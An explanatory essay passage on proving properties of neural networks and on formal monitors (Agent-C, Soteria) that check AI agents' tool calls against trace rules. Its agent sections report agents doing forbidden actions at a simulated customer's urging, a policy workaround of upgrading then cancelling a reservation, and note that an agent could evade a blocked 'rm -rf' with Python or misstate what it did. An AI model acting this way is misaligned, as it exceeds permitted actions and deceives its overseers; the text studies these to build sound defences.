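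A better search would find the violation, and training could repair it by changing the weight −0.1 to −0.09. The second neuron then subtracts only 0.0756, so the output rises with x₁ for all inputs between 0 and 5. This comparison of slopes proves the property because it covers every input in the region, including those not tried during training.

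## Proving that a trained network meets its specification

Comparing slopes by hand is feasible for a network with three neurons. Verifiers have to prove properties of networks with thousands or millions of neurons, but a network with two is enough to explain how they work:

y = ρ(x) + ρ(−x)

The output is the distance between x and 0. The specification requires y ≤ 1 for every x from −1 to 1.

### Bounds and cases

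Interval arithmetic, the technique that needs the least computation, calculates the lowest and highest value of each neuron separately. If x lies between −1 and 1, then so does −x, so ρ(x) and ρ(−x) each lie between 0 and 1 and their sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the specification, because the calculation does not account for the fact that both neurons depend on the same x and can never equal 1 at the same time.

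Linear bounds retain this connection. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ρ(x) never rises above the straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), so ρ(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2. By symmetry, ρ(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. When we add the two bounds, x cancels:

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

This proves the specification, as does a case split on the sign of x. If x ≥ 0, then y = x ≤ 1. If x ≤ 0, then y = −x ≤ 1. Neither case needs an approximation, because ρ is linear once the sign of its input is known.

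### Branch and bound

Bound propagation extends linear bounds to larger networks. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the neuron returns z, and if u ≤ 0, it returns 0. Otherwise the neuron is undecided, and the verifier uses the line

ρ(z) ≤ u · (z − l)/(u − l)

With l = −1 and u = 1, this is the bound (z + 1)/2. *ConstraintFlow* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2024) explains how the verifier DeepPoly applies the rule in deep networks, where z depends on earlier neurons. DeepPoly replaces those neurons with their own linear bounds, layer by layer, until it has a bound it can evaluate. This back-substitution is the most computationally intensive part of the analysis.

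Linear bounds are often too loose. For example, take

v = ρ(x) − ρ(−x) − x

which is 0 for every x. To bound v from above, a verifier needs a lower bound for ρ(−x), and −αx is a valid one for any α from 0 to 1. For x between −1 and 1, the choice α = 0 proves only v ≤ 1. The choice α = ½ proves v ≤ ½, and no other α does better. But if the verifier splits on the sign of x, v comes out as exactly 0 in both cases.

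Branch and bound combines the two techniques:

1. Compute linear bounds for the whole problem. If they prove the property, stop.
2. Otherwise, choose an undecided neuron and split the problem into two cases, one for each sign of its input.
3. Compute new bounds for each case, and keep splitting the cases that remain unproved.

Tools usually search for counterexamples as well. Some split the range of an input instead of a neuron. If every neuron in a case has a known sign, the network is linear there, and linear programming (a standard method for solving linear inequalities) gives an exact answer. Splitting on neurons therefore always ends with the right answer, apart from rounding. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools in this annual contest run branch and bound on GPUs. The winner,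 α,β-CROWN, also adjusts slopes such as α by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts weights.

### Reluplex and Marabou

Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, and its successor Marabou are constraint solvers. They use separate variables for a neuron's input and output. In the example, where a and b are the output variables, a counterexample must satisfy −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, a + b > 1, a = ρ(x) and b = ρ(−x).

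The solver first ignores the last two equations and looks for values that satisfy the linear constraints, such as x = 0, a = 2 and b = 0. But a should be ρ(0) = 0. Changing a to 0 violates a + b > 1, and changing x to 2 violates x ≤ 1. If several such repairs fail, the solver splits on the sign of x. When x ≥ 0, the equations give a = x and b = 0, so x would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible. The other case fails in the same way. Repairs are useful because they often settle the question before the solver has to split on many neurons.

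NeuralSAT, another tool in the competition, uses a technique from solvers for ordinary logic. When it finds that a combination of signs is impossible, it records the reason and skips other combinations that would fail for the same reason.

### Why the problem is hard

A network with k undecided neurons can require up to 2ᵏ cases. The ACAS Xu networks for avoiding aircraft collisions have 300 neurons each, so each network could require up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good bounds usually eliminate almost all of these cases, but no known method avoids exponential growth for every network.

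Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a linear specification is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues stated this in 2017, and Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange later repaired flaws in the proof. The problem is in NP because linear programming can quickly find a counterexample given the right sign of every neuron's input. It is NP-hard because a network can encode any Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problem. One of the competition's benchmarks, SAT ReLU, consists of such networks.

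For example, the condition "p or q or not r", where 1 means true and 0 means false, becomes the neuron ρ(r − p − q), which returns 1 if the condition is false and 0 if it is true. The network's inputs can also be fractions, so each variable gets an extra term, ρ(p) − ρ(2p − 1), which measures how far p is from the nearer of 0 and 1. The network's output is the sum of the neurons for all the conditions and the extra terms for all the variables. This sum is 0 exactly when every variable is 0 or 1 and every condition is true, so the specification "the output is always positive" holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network, or even just on those with one hidden layer, would therefore also be fast on every such puzzle.

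One input that violates a specification is enough to refute it, but some specifications that hold have no short proof unless NP = coNP. The same is true of equations in Łukasiewicz logic.

These results concern networks with a fixed number of inputs, but graph neural networks accept graphs of any size, such as molecules. Sälzer and Lange proved that no algorithm can decide, for every network that classifies whole graphs, whether some graph produces an output of a given kind. An algorithm does exist for networks that classify single nodes if each node has a limited number of neighbours, because the result for a node then depends only on a limited region around it. Bollig describes an undecidability result for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time.

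With Eric Alsmann, Sälzer and Lange also studied transformer encoders, which process a whole sequence at once. The question of whether such a network accepts any input is undecidable for the idealised transformers common in theoretical work. It becomes decidable when numbers have fixed precision, but in some settings it is NEXPTIME-hard, and so provably harder than any problem in NP. For a deployed language model with a fixed context window, the question is decidable in principle, but there are far too many possible inputs to try them all.

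### What verifiers can prove in 2026

The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 3,373 questions in its main track. Each question consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one cost 150. The table shows five of the tools:

| Tool | Specifications proved | Counterexamples found | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
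| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

SuperSimple is a baseline that searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never splits. It found almost as many counterexamples as the leading tools but proved about a quarter as many specifications, so most of the harder proofs depend on splitting.

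Verifiers have improved markedly on the 186 ACAS Xu questions. When researchers first posed them, answers took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all of them within a limit of 116 seconds per question, proving 139 specifications and refuting 47. Tools can also check some properties that compare two runs of a network. On 50 new questions about whether ACAS Xu networks are monotone, four tools found a counterexample every time.

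The largest network was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights and 150,528 input values. Its 18 specifications stated that small changes to an image would not alter its class. Some allowed changes to a single pixel and others to every pixel. α,β-CROWN proved all 18, but only 123 of 200 specifications for two image transformers with about 70,000 weights each. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the designers of the transformer benchmark had removed the specifications that simple linear bounds could prove. Still, the size of a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. If the inputs vary only slightly, most neurons in a ReLU network keep the same sign, so the verifier has few cases to consider. Transformers also multiply values that both depend on the input, which linear bounds approximate less well.

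The Relusplitter benchmark makes proofs harder without changing the function that a network computes. It rewrites the network into an equivalent one with more undecided neurons. The new network meets the same specifications, but proving this takes longer. The benchmark mixes original and rewritten networks. PyRAT answered 78% of its questions, and the two best tools answered all of them.

Training can work in the opposite direction and produce networks that are easier to verify. One benchmark uses image classifiers that researchers trained for this purpose. Its figures show the price of asking for more robustness:

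| Permitted change per pixel | Images classified correctly | Correct and proved robust |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

Both rows describe networks of the same design. With the larger change, the verifier can prove robustness for only about a third of the images, and the network makes many more mistakes on unaltered images.

### Certificates

The competition requires a tool that reports a violation to supply the input that causes it, which the organisers then run through the network, but it requires no evidence for a reported proof. On the two image transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 specifications, 77 more than the winner. ACT may have a better method for transformers, but the benchmark's designers had removed most specifications for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may fail to expose unsound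 verifiers. ACT also gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks.

A certificate would settle the matter. For a proof by case splitting, it records the tree of cases and, for each final case, evidence that the linear constraints contradict each other. Farkas' lemma guarantees that this evidence can be a short list of numbers. According to the lemma, a set of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when one can multiply them by nonnegative numbers and add them up to get a false statement, such as 0 ≤ −1. For example:

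- x + y ≤ 1
- −2x − 2y ≤ −3

Adding twice the first inequality to the second gives 0 ≤ −1. The certificate is the pair of multipliers (2, 1), and checking it takes a few multiplications and additions, no matter how long the solver took to find it.

A certificate for y = ρ(x) + ρ(−x) could consist of one split on the sign of x. If x ≥ 0, a counterexample would require x ≤ 1 and −x < −1. If x ≤ 0, it would require −x ≤ 1 and x < −1. In both cases, adding the two inequalities with multipliers (1, 1) gives 0 < 0. With linear bounds, the certificate needs no split, because a ≤ (x + 1)/2, b ≤ (1 − x)/2 and −a − b < −1 add up to 0 < 0. The checker must then also confirm that the two bounds are valid for ρ. Each case is easy to check, but a certificate can contain exponentially many cases.

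Omri Isac and colleagues extended Marabou in 2022 so that it produces certificates of this kind. The original checker was a C++ program, and its own bugs or rounding errors could make it accept a wrong proof. Remi Desmartin and colleagues therefore wrote another in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover, and proved that the checker is correct. With such a checker, a proof like the one about vancomycin doses would no longer depend on trusting Marabou's answer. Ladner and colleagues name certificates as a longer-term requirement for the competition. Certificates would be especially useful for Vibecheck, the runner-up, because Claude Opus 4.8 wrote most of its code over two months.

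Another option is to prove that the verifier's rules are sound before using them. Singh and colleagues created a small language for describing verifiers and described DeepPoly in 13 lines of it. A general-purpose solver then checks each rule, for example that the line u · (z − l)/(u − l) is never below ρ(z) when l ≤ z ≤ u and l < 0 < u. One such check covers many networks, unlike a certificate, which is for one answer about one network. However, the check applies only to the 13-line description and does not show whether the existing implementation, which has thousands of lines of C code, follows that description.

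### Compact proofs

Branch and bound does not use any explanation of how a network works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such explanations by reverse engineering the weights. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) investigated whether an explanation can shorten a proof. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention layer and about 8,300 weights, to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models are right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

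The theorems give a lower limit for this accuracy, averaged over all inputs. Here one can run the model on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but requires a very long proof. Gross and colleagues wanted shorter proofs, so they first worked out how the models find the largest number. Attention determines how much each of the four numbers contributes to the output. The models give a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, so the largest gets most of the attention, and the models copy it to the output.

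The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. They measured the length of a proof by the arithmetic operations needed to calculate its result:

| Proof strategy | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
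| Consider only two numbers at a time | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, without an adjustment for shared variables | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

The second strategy works because attention computes a weighted average. For example, the model must be right on the input 50, 7, 20, 31 if it is right on every input that contains 50, ends in 31, and has either 7 or 20 as its only other number. The proof is about four million times shorter than one that runs every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower.

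Considering two numbers at a time takes even less computation, but the proof must assume the worst case for everything it does not consider together. Suppose one part of a model adds y to a score and another part subtracts y, where y is between 0 and 10. The two parts cancel, but a proof that bounds them separately must allow for 0 from the first part and −10 from the second, just as interval arithmetic allowed both ρ(x) and ρ(−x) to be 1. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the average effect of the shared variable into one part before they take the worst case. This doubled the accuracy they could prove with about the same amount of computation.

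More faithful explanations also gave better results. Some strategies assume that attention depends only on the size of a number, which is nearly true of all the models. Among proofs of the same type and length, the limits were generally tighter for models that fit this assumption more closely.

The unexplained part of the network caused the most trouble. The attention scores come from a product of several matrices, and a single pattern, greater attention to larger numbers, accounts for almost all of that product. Its strength is about 7,800, compared with 13 for the next strongest pattern. Simplifying each matrix in the same way before multiplying would take less computation, but the proof would then have to allow for the small errors in the separate matrices combining in the worst possible way. The resulting error limit is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof establishes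 nothing useful about accuracy.

The reason is easier to see in a sum of 1,000 numbers between −0.01 and 0.01 whose signs follow no pattern. The sum will typically be about 0.3 or less, because most of the numbers cancel. But a proof that uses only the range of each number must allow for a sum of 10. A tighter bound requires either a reason why the numbers cancel or a calculation that includes all of them. Gross and colleagues call such errors structureless. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why the errors stay small, in which case worst-case proofs would give looser bounds with every layer. They suggest researchers may have to settle for heuristic estimates of typical behaviour.

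This is direct evidence that missing structure lengthens proofs, though it comes from tiny models on one task, and a better strategy than these 102 may exist. An ordinary program for the same task keeps the largest number seen so far and replaces it whenever a larger one appears. A few lines of induction prove that program correct for lists of any length. Proving that a transformer with 8,300 weights is right at least 95% of the time on lists of four takes 34 million operations.

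*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to test any explanation of a network's mechanism, since an accurate explanation should give a tight limit and a simple one should give a short proof. It lists two later projects that use the method, including Wu and colleagues' study of networks trained on the operations of finite groups.

### Networks written from a specification

If proofs are long because nobody knows a network's structure, they should be short for a network that someone designed. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a specification in ordinary language and a fixed architecture for a small network. The model wrote a Python program that sets every weight without using training data. They then tried to prove that the network gives the right answer on every permitted input.

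The proofs apply to the 32-bit floating-point arithmetic in which the networks run, whatever the order of the additions. This arithmetic can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ (16,777,216) exactly. If a neuron's weights and inputs are whole numbers, and the absolute values of all the terms in its sum add up to no more than 2²⁴, then no partial sum is rounded and every order gives the same result. The same argument works for short binary fractions such as 0.25. These networks therefore avoid the gap between real-valued proofs and deployed networks that Szász and colleagues exploited.

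The network for Luhn's rule, which detects mistyped card numbers, shows how short a proof can be. The rule doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The number is valid if the total is a multiple of 10. There are 10¹⁶ strings of 16 digits, too many to test. But the network's hidden neurons all depend only on this total, which lies between 0 and 144, so checking 145 values proves the network correct for every string. The check takes 0.1 seconds. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained networks with the same architecture on over ten million examples, but these did no better than guessing.

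The researchers chose a suitable proof method for each of 15 networks and obtained these results:

| Outcome | Networks |
|---|---|
| Proved exact on first submission | 11 |
| Proved exact after one correction | 1 |
| Proved accurate to within $1.90 (a tax calculation) | 1 |
| No exact answer exists (noisy signals and motion) | 2 |

The corrected network calculates the day of the week. The language model had written 4 instead of 5 for one constant, so every answer was off by a day. Each proof took about a minute or less.

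The proofs also revealed limits that tests had missed. A network for finding shortest paths had passed every test on graphs with up to 200 nodes, but the proof shows that it is correct only for distances up to 4,096 and returns 4,096 for anything longer. In another experiment, the researchers altered single weights, and 567 of the changes made a network inexact. The proofs detected all 567, while 20,000 random tests missed 42.

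To test the language model more fairly, Bhattacharjee and colleagues generated 30 new specifications with random details and gave each to a fresh session of Claude Opus 5.5. All 25 networks for check digits, routing tables and calendars were provably exact on the first attempt. In one run, the five tax networks were accurate to within 11 cents at every whole-dollar income, but only one was proved to stay within $1 whatever the order of additions. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model, passed on 23 of the same specifications, and on 25 when allowed longer reasoning and the ability to run its code.

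The specifications were new but of familiar types, and the prompt contained a hint about one useful construction. None of the networks is a transformer. Every task already had a short, complete set of rules, and the researchers concede that an ordinary program is simpler if only the rule is needed. They think certified networks could be useful in hardware that runs only networks, or as exact parts of larger models.

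These networks are also not learned components, since a program sets their weights by stated rules. The proof for Luhn's rule was short because the designer had made every hidden neuron depend on one meaningful total, and the person writing the proof knew this. Training produces weights without such a description, so the verifier has to find any useful structure or do without it.

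## Formal rules for what an AI agent may do

An AI agent acts through tools, and an ordinary program runs each tool call. That program can check the call against a written rule and block it, whatever happened inside the model. Rules can therefore be enforced on an agent's actions even though nobody can yet prove much about the weights of a large language model, let alone about an agent that calls one in a loop. The rules apply to the agent's trace, the recorded sequence of its actions and their results. Traces are easier to write rules about than weights because people named the tools and know what "cancel reservation RES123" means.

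### Contracts and trace rules

A tool contract states what must hold before and after a single call. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment tool. The agent must meet the precondition that the amount is positive and the payment method is valid. The tool must meet the postcondition that it returns a confirmation number.

Many policies concern several calls and their order. An airline might require its agent to look up a reservation before cancelling it. As a formula about traces, this becomes

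∀c: Cancel. ∃g: LookUp. g ≺ c ∧ id(g) = id(c)

For every call c to the cancellation tool, there must be a call g to the lookup tool that comes before c (written g ≺ c) and has the same reservation number. Here are two traces to test it on:

| Step | Permitted trace | Forbidden trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | LookUp(RES123) | LookUp(RES456) |
| 2 | Cancel(RES123) | Cancel(RES123) |

The second trace contains a lookup before the cancellation, but for the wrong reservation. A monitor can detect this when the agent proposes the second call, before the tool runs. If the monitor blocks the call, the agent can look up RES123 and try again.

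An agent can satisfy this rule by never cancelling anything, or by ignoring what the lookup returned. He and colleagues therefore also write rules about results. For example, the agent may cancel only if an earlier check on the same reservation confirmed that the passenger has not yet flown any part of it. Another rule requires the refund amount to depend on data from an earlier lookup, which prevents the agent from making up a figure. An agent that refunded twice the price would still satisfy this rule, since the doubled amount also depends on the lookup.

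### Agent-C: checking each call

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present a monitor called Agent-C. In its specification language, the rule above is

Before(Cancel(id = x), True, LookUp(id = y), x == y)

where "True" means that the rule applies to every value of x. "After" works in the other direction and can require an agent that opens a file to close it later. "Seq" requires two calls to occur in a given order, "Exists" requires a call to occur at least once, and "Forall" restricts the inputs of every call to a tool. Rules can also query the tools' own data, for instance to find out whether an order belongs to the customer who has logged in.

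When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace, translates the trace and the rules into first-order logic, and uses the constraint solver Z3 to check whether any continuation of the trace satisfies all the rules. If the trace consists only of Cancel(RES123), Agent-C rejects the call, because no later call can put a lookup before the cancellation. If the agent has opened a file, Agent-C lets it continue, because it can still close the file later. Agent-C also rejects a call if Z3 reaches no answer. This prevents a bad call from getting through when the solver fails, though it can also block a harmless one.

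Kamath and colleagues prove two theorems about traces that comply with the rules, meaning that some continuation of the trace would satisfy the rules. First, if a trace complies and Agent-C returns a tool call, the trace with this call added also complies. Second, every run that ends normally complies. A run can also end with an error status, when the model stops although a required call is still outstanding. The theorems therefore allow a run in which the agent never closes the file, but such a run does not count as ending normally. The continuation only has to be logically possible, so it may depend, for example, on a login succeeding when the real login service is down.

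Both theorems assume that the functions querying the tools' data return correct answers and that no other process changes that data during the run. Suppose Agent-C confirms that an order is pending, but a warehouse employee ships it before the agent cancels it. The cancellation passes Agent-C's check even though the order is no longer pending.

The tests used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. There were 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. With Agent-C, no run broke a rule. The table compares this with the same models running freely, and a task counts as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule:

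| Model and domain | Runs without violations, no monitor | Successes, no monitor | Successes with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

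The smallest model in the table gained the most, because it had broken the most rules. In 17 further retail tasks, the simulated customer tried to make the agent do something forbidden, such as sending a refund to a different account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did what the customer wanted in 29% of these tasks without a monitor, and in none with Agent-C. This result is better evidence than the perfect score for following the rules, because the researchers listed the harmful actions for each task separately. The checks made Qwen3-32B about 44% slower on ordinary tasks.

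### Soteria: checking the plan first

A monitor that checks one tool call at a time can leave an agent stuck partway through a task, because the agent may already have taken steps it cannot undo when the monitor refuses a call. Soteria, a system published by He and colleagues in November 2026, therefore makes the agent write a plan before it calls any tool. The plan is a small program whose steps are tool calls and whose branches depend on the results of those calls.

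One of their examples is a plan for cancelling a reservation. It looks up the reservation, calculates how long ago the customer booked, and cancels if this was at most 24 hours ago. Otherwise it declines the request. Soteria translates the plan into Dafny, an automatic program verifier, and checks three things:

1. Every call meets the tool's precondition.
2. The plan cannot get stuck. Here the two branches cover every case, since the number of hours is either at most 24 or more than 24.
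3. Every path through the plan satisfies the trace rules.

The third check fails because one path reaches the cancellation without checking whether the passenger has already flown. Soteria reports the broken rule to the model, which can revise the plan up to eight times. The model can also build a plan from smaller plans for standard procedures that Soteria has already verified. With these, 65 of 68 plans passed, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

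During the run, the model receives the remaining steps of the plan but may depart from them. A monitor therefore checks every proposed call against the contracts and the trace rules. If the monitor blocks a call, the model can use the plan to continue. The monitor cannot block an omission, such as not reading a file back after writing it. It can detect an omission only at the end of the task, whereas the check on the plan can detect one before the task starts.

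He and colleagues state three assumptions under which a verified plan satisfies the rules on every path:

- The contracts describe the tools correctly.
- Whenever the plan hands a decision to a language model, the result meets the condition that the plan sets for it. Soteria checks this during the run and stops if repeated attempts fail.
- The plan contains no loops. Soteria rejects plans that do, so a verified plan cannot go on forever.

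The guarantee also relies on what the tools reported, which may no longer be true when the agent acts. For example, if a check at noon shows that the passenger has not flown and the agent cancels at 12:10, the trace satisfies the rule even if the flight left at 12:05.

The researchers tested Soteria on 207 tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Toolathlon, the third benchmark, consists of long tasks with files and documents. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6:

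| Benchmark | Completed, no guard | Completed without violations, no guard | Completed without violations, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50 tasks) | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail (114 tasks) | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon (43 tasks) | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

No run with Soteria broke a rule with any of the four models. This is to be expected, since the monitor enforces the same 98 formulas that the researchers used to count violations. The gain in completed tasks is more surprising. In the retail tasks, Opus without a plan often gathered all the information it needed but then transferred the customer to a human employee. It made the required change in only 57% of the tasks that called for one, compared with 100% when it had a plan. On Toolathlon, however, Soteria lowered the share of tasks that Opus completed at all from 30.2% to 18.6%.

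The gain is less certain for smaller models. In five repeated runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and only three revisions per plan, Soteria completed 50.8% on average and AgentSpec, an older monitor, completed 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Planning also adds to the cost of each task. With Opus, an airline task cost about $0.80 with Soteria and $0.32 without it.

Verifying the plan did little for safety on its own. In the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini broke 13 rules with an unverified plan and 10 with a verified one, because it did not always follow the plan. Only the monitor reduced the violations to zero.

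Both systems control only what the agent does through its tools. An agent can still tell a customer that it has cancelled a reservation when it has not, because the trace does not include what the agent says. An agent with a powerful tool can also get around a rule. One of the Toolathlon rules forbids the command "rm -rf", which deletes a folder and everything in it, but a short Python program can delete the same files.

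### When two rules conflict

An agent can satisfy any number of "Before" rules by doing nothing. Rules that prescribe a decision are different, because they can demand opposite things. Suppose a shop's agent handles refunds by two rules, where request(d, c) is a request on day d after the purchase for an item in condition c:

- request(d, c) → approve, if d ≤ 30
- request(d, used) → refuse

The rules terminate, because each turns a request into a verdict and no rule applies to a verdict. Their left sides overlap on request(d, used) when d is at most 30. A request to return a used item on day 10 can therefore produce either "approve" or "refuse". Both are normal forms, so this critical pair does not join, and the agent's answer depends on which rule it applies. A program that computes critical pairs will always find this conflict, while a test suite might not include a request that triggers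 it.

Knuth–Bendix completion would add a rule such as approve → refuse. The rules would then be convergent, and the shop would never approve a refund again. A sensible repair has to deal with the overlap itself:

| Repair | Used item, day 10 |
|---|---|
| The refusal rule has priority | Refuse |
| The approval rule has priority | Approve |
| A new rule for used items within 30 days has priority over both | Send to an employee |

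Giving one rule priority over another has the same effect as adding a condition to the lower-priority rule. In the first repair, the approval rule becomes request(d, c) → approve, if d ≤ 30 and c is not "used". The new rule in the third repair also needs its priority, because otherwise it would only add a third possible answer.

All three repairs make the rules convergent and give the same answers as before for unused items on day 10 and used items on day 45. The critical pair shows that nobody has yet chosen between these policies, but mathematics provides no reason to prefer one. Somebody with authority over the policy has to choose, based on whether the shop can resell used goods, what it has promised its customers and what the law requires.

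This test does not detect cases that the rules fail to cover. For example, neither rule covers an unused item on day 45, so that request is already a normal form and the agent has no verdict to give. Finding such gaps takes a separate check that the rules cover every case, like the one Isabelle requires for function definitions.

### Does a team of agents reach one outcome?

When several agents work on a task together, the order in which they act can also change the result. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which it does not. The theorem has the form of Newman's lemma and assumes that the agents cannot go on forever making productive steps, meaning steps that change the state of the work in a way that matters. Under this assumption, all orders lead to equivalent final states if and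 only if every local conflict can be resolved. A local conflict is a pair of possible next steps that the agents cannot take in either order with the same result. It can be resolved if, whichever step is taken first, further productive steps can lead to equivalent states.

This is a strong demand, because the state consists of three parts that must all agree:

- a record of what each agent did and produced
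- the list of tasks, with their status and the agent assigned to each
- the links between the two, with the evidence that each piece of work is done

Two states can count as equivalent if they differ only in details such as identification numbers and unimportant timestamps, but not if they differ in who was responsible for what. If either of two agents could write a summary, the two branches have different authors even when the text is identical, and later steps can hardly change who wrote it.

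Language models make the condition even harder to meet. If a model can give different answers in the same situation, each answer counts as a possible next step, so all of them would have to lead to equivalent outcomes. A finite set of rewrite rules has a finite list of critical pairs to check, but there is no such list here. Zhang and colleagues define conflicts by the states that a team can reach, and agents that write free text may reach infinitely many. The termination assumption also restricts agents, though a step limit can enforce it. The theorem therefore suits tightly structured workflows better than open-ended collaboration. Zhang and colleagues present it in an appendix as a supplementary result, and their experiments concern other properties.

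### From written policy to logic

Airlines and shops write their policies in ordinary language, so someone has to translate them into formulas. He and his colleagues had a language model draft the formulas, then checked them by hand against the policy, clause by clause. This took a few hours for each benchmark. When they audited their experimental results, they still found rules to correct and others to add.

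Kouvaras, Mantenoglou and Artikis (2026), in *LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation*, measured how well language models translate into formal rules. Their method, genRTEC, produces rules in the Run-Time Event Calculus, a logic for events and the conditions they start or end. For example, a rule can set a member's vote on a motion to "aye" when the member votes aye while voting is open. A program can apply these rules to a stream of events to calculate when each condition holds.

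The prompts first explain the logic and give two worked translations for each of its two ways to define a condition. They then list the possible events and describe one concept at a time in English. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each translated seven sets of rules five times, including protocols for voting, negotiation and formal argument. Kouvaras and colleagues used two measures to compare the results with rules written by experts. Syntactic similarity, from 0 to 1, shows how closely the rules match in form, and so how much work it would take to correct the generated ones. The f1-score compares the periods that the two sets of rules produce on the same data. It combines the share of the detected time that is correct with the share of the correct time that is detected. If an obligation lasts 100 minutes and the generated rules detect 80 of these and nothing else, the two shares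 are 1 and 0.8, and the f1-score is 2 · 1 · 0.8 / (1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.89.

At least one model achieved a perfect or nearly perfect F1 score on each of the six sets with available data, but the best model varied. Claude did best on voting and GPT-5 on argument, and a user without expert rules to compare against would not know which translation to trust. The English descriptions were also more precise than most company policies, with numbered conditions and advance notice of concepts that the prompts would define later.

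Some small mistakes changed a rule's meaning a great deal. In the protocol for arguments, a concession takes effect if it is not objectionable or if nobody objects to it. Claude sometimes translated this "or" as "and". Of the four possible cases, the original rule lets the concession take effect in three, but the translation does so only when the concession is not objectionable and nobody objects to it.

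In the voting protocol, Gemini left out the rule that clears all votes when a new round begins. Suppose two members vote aye in the first round and stay silent in the second, where a third member votes nay. Without that rule, the record still shows two ayes alongside the one nay, so a majority rule would carry the motion even though the only vote in that round was against it. One could correctly prove that the system never carries a motion without a majority of recorded votes, but anyone who read "recorded votes" as "votes in this round" would draw a false conclusion. Having a proof can even make matters worse, because people may then stop looking for mistakes.

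Experts make such mistakes too. The retail policy in Kamath and colleagues' tests allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. Their formula for the second option requires only that the payment method's name contain "gift_card". By itself, this condition would also allow a refund to somebody else's gift card, though they call it a faithful translation.

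He and colleagues describe an airline task in which GPT-5.4-mini, running without a guard, upgraded a reservation to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. They call this a workaround that the policy does not permit. But their eligibility formula requires only an earlier lookup that shows a business-class cabin or one of three other grounds. An agent would satisfy both of their cancellation rules if it upgraded the reservation, looked it up again, confirmed that the passenger had not flown and then cancelled.

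### OpenAI's Model Spec

AI companies also write rules for their models in ordinary language, without translating them into logic. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, a "formal framework", where "formal" means explicit and official. Agent-C can decide whether a trace complies with its own rules, but no program can do this for the Model Spec.

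In October 2026, OpenAI moved further away from detailed rules with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which organises its guidance around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the update drops most of the rules on style. The firm safety boundaries remain. OpenAI says it made the change because models need to use good judgment in situations their instructions do not address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

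In the refund example, a model would use judgment to handle the unused item on day 45, which no shop rule covers. The Model Spec's "chain of command" explains which instructions apply and how to resolve conflicts between them. It serves the same purpose as the priorities between the two refund rules, but a model has to interpret it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Similarly, an example with an unused item on day 10 wouldn't help anyone decide about a used one. A rulebook in ordinary language most needs examples for cases where its principles conflict, and no program can compute a list of those cases.

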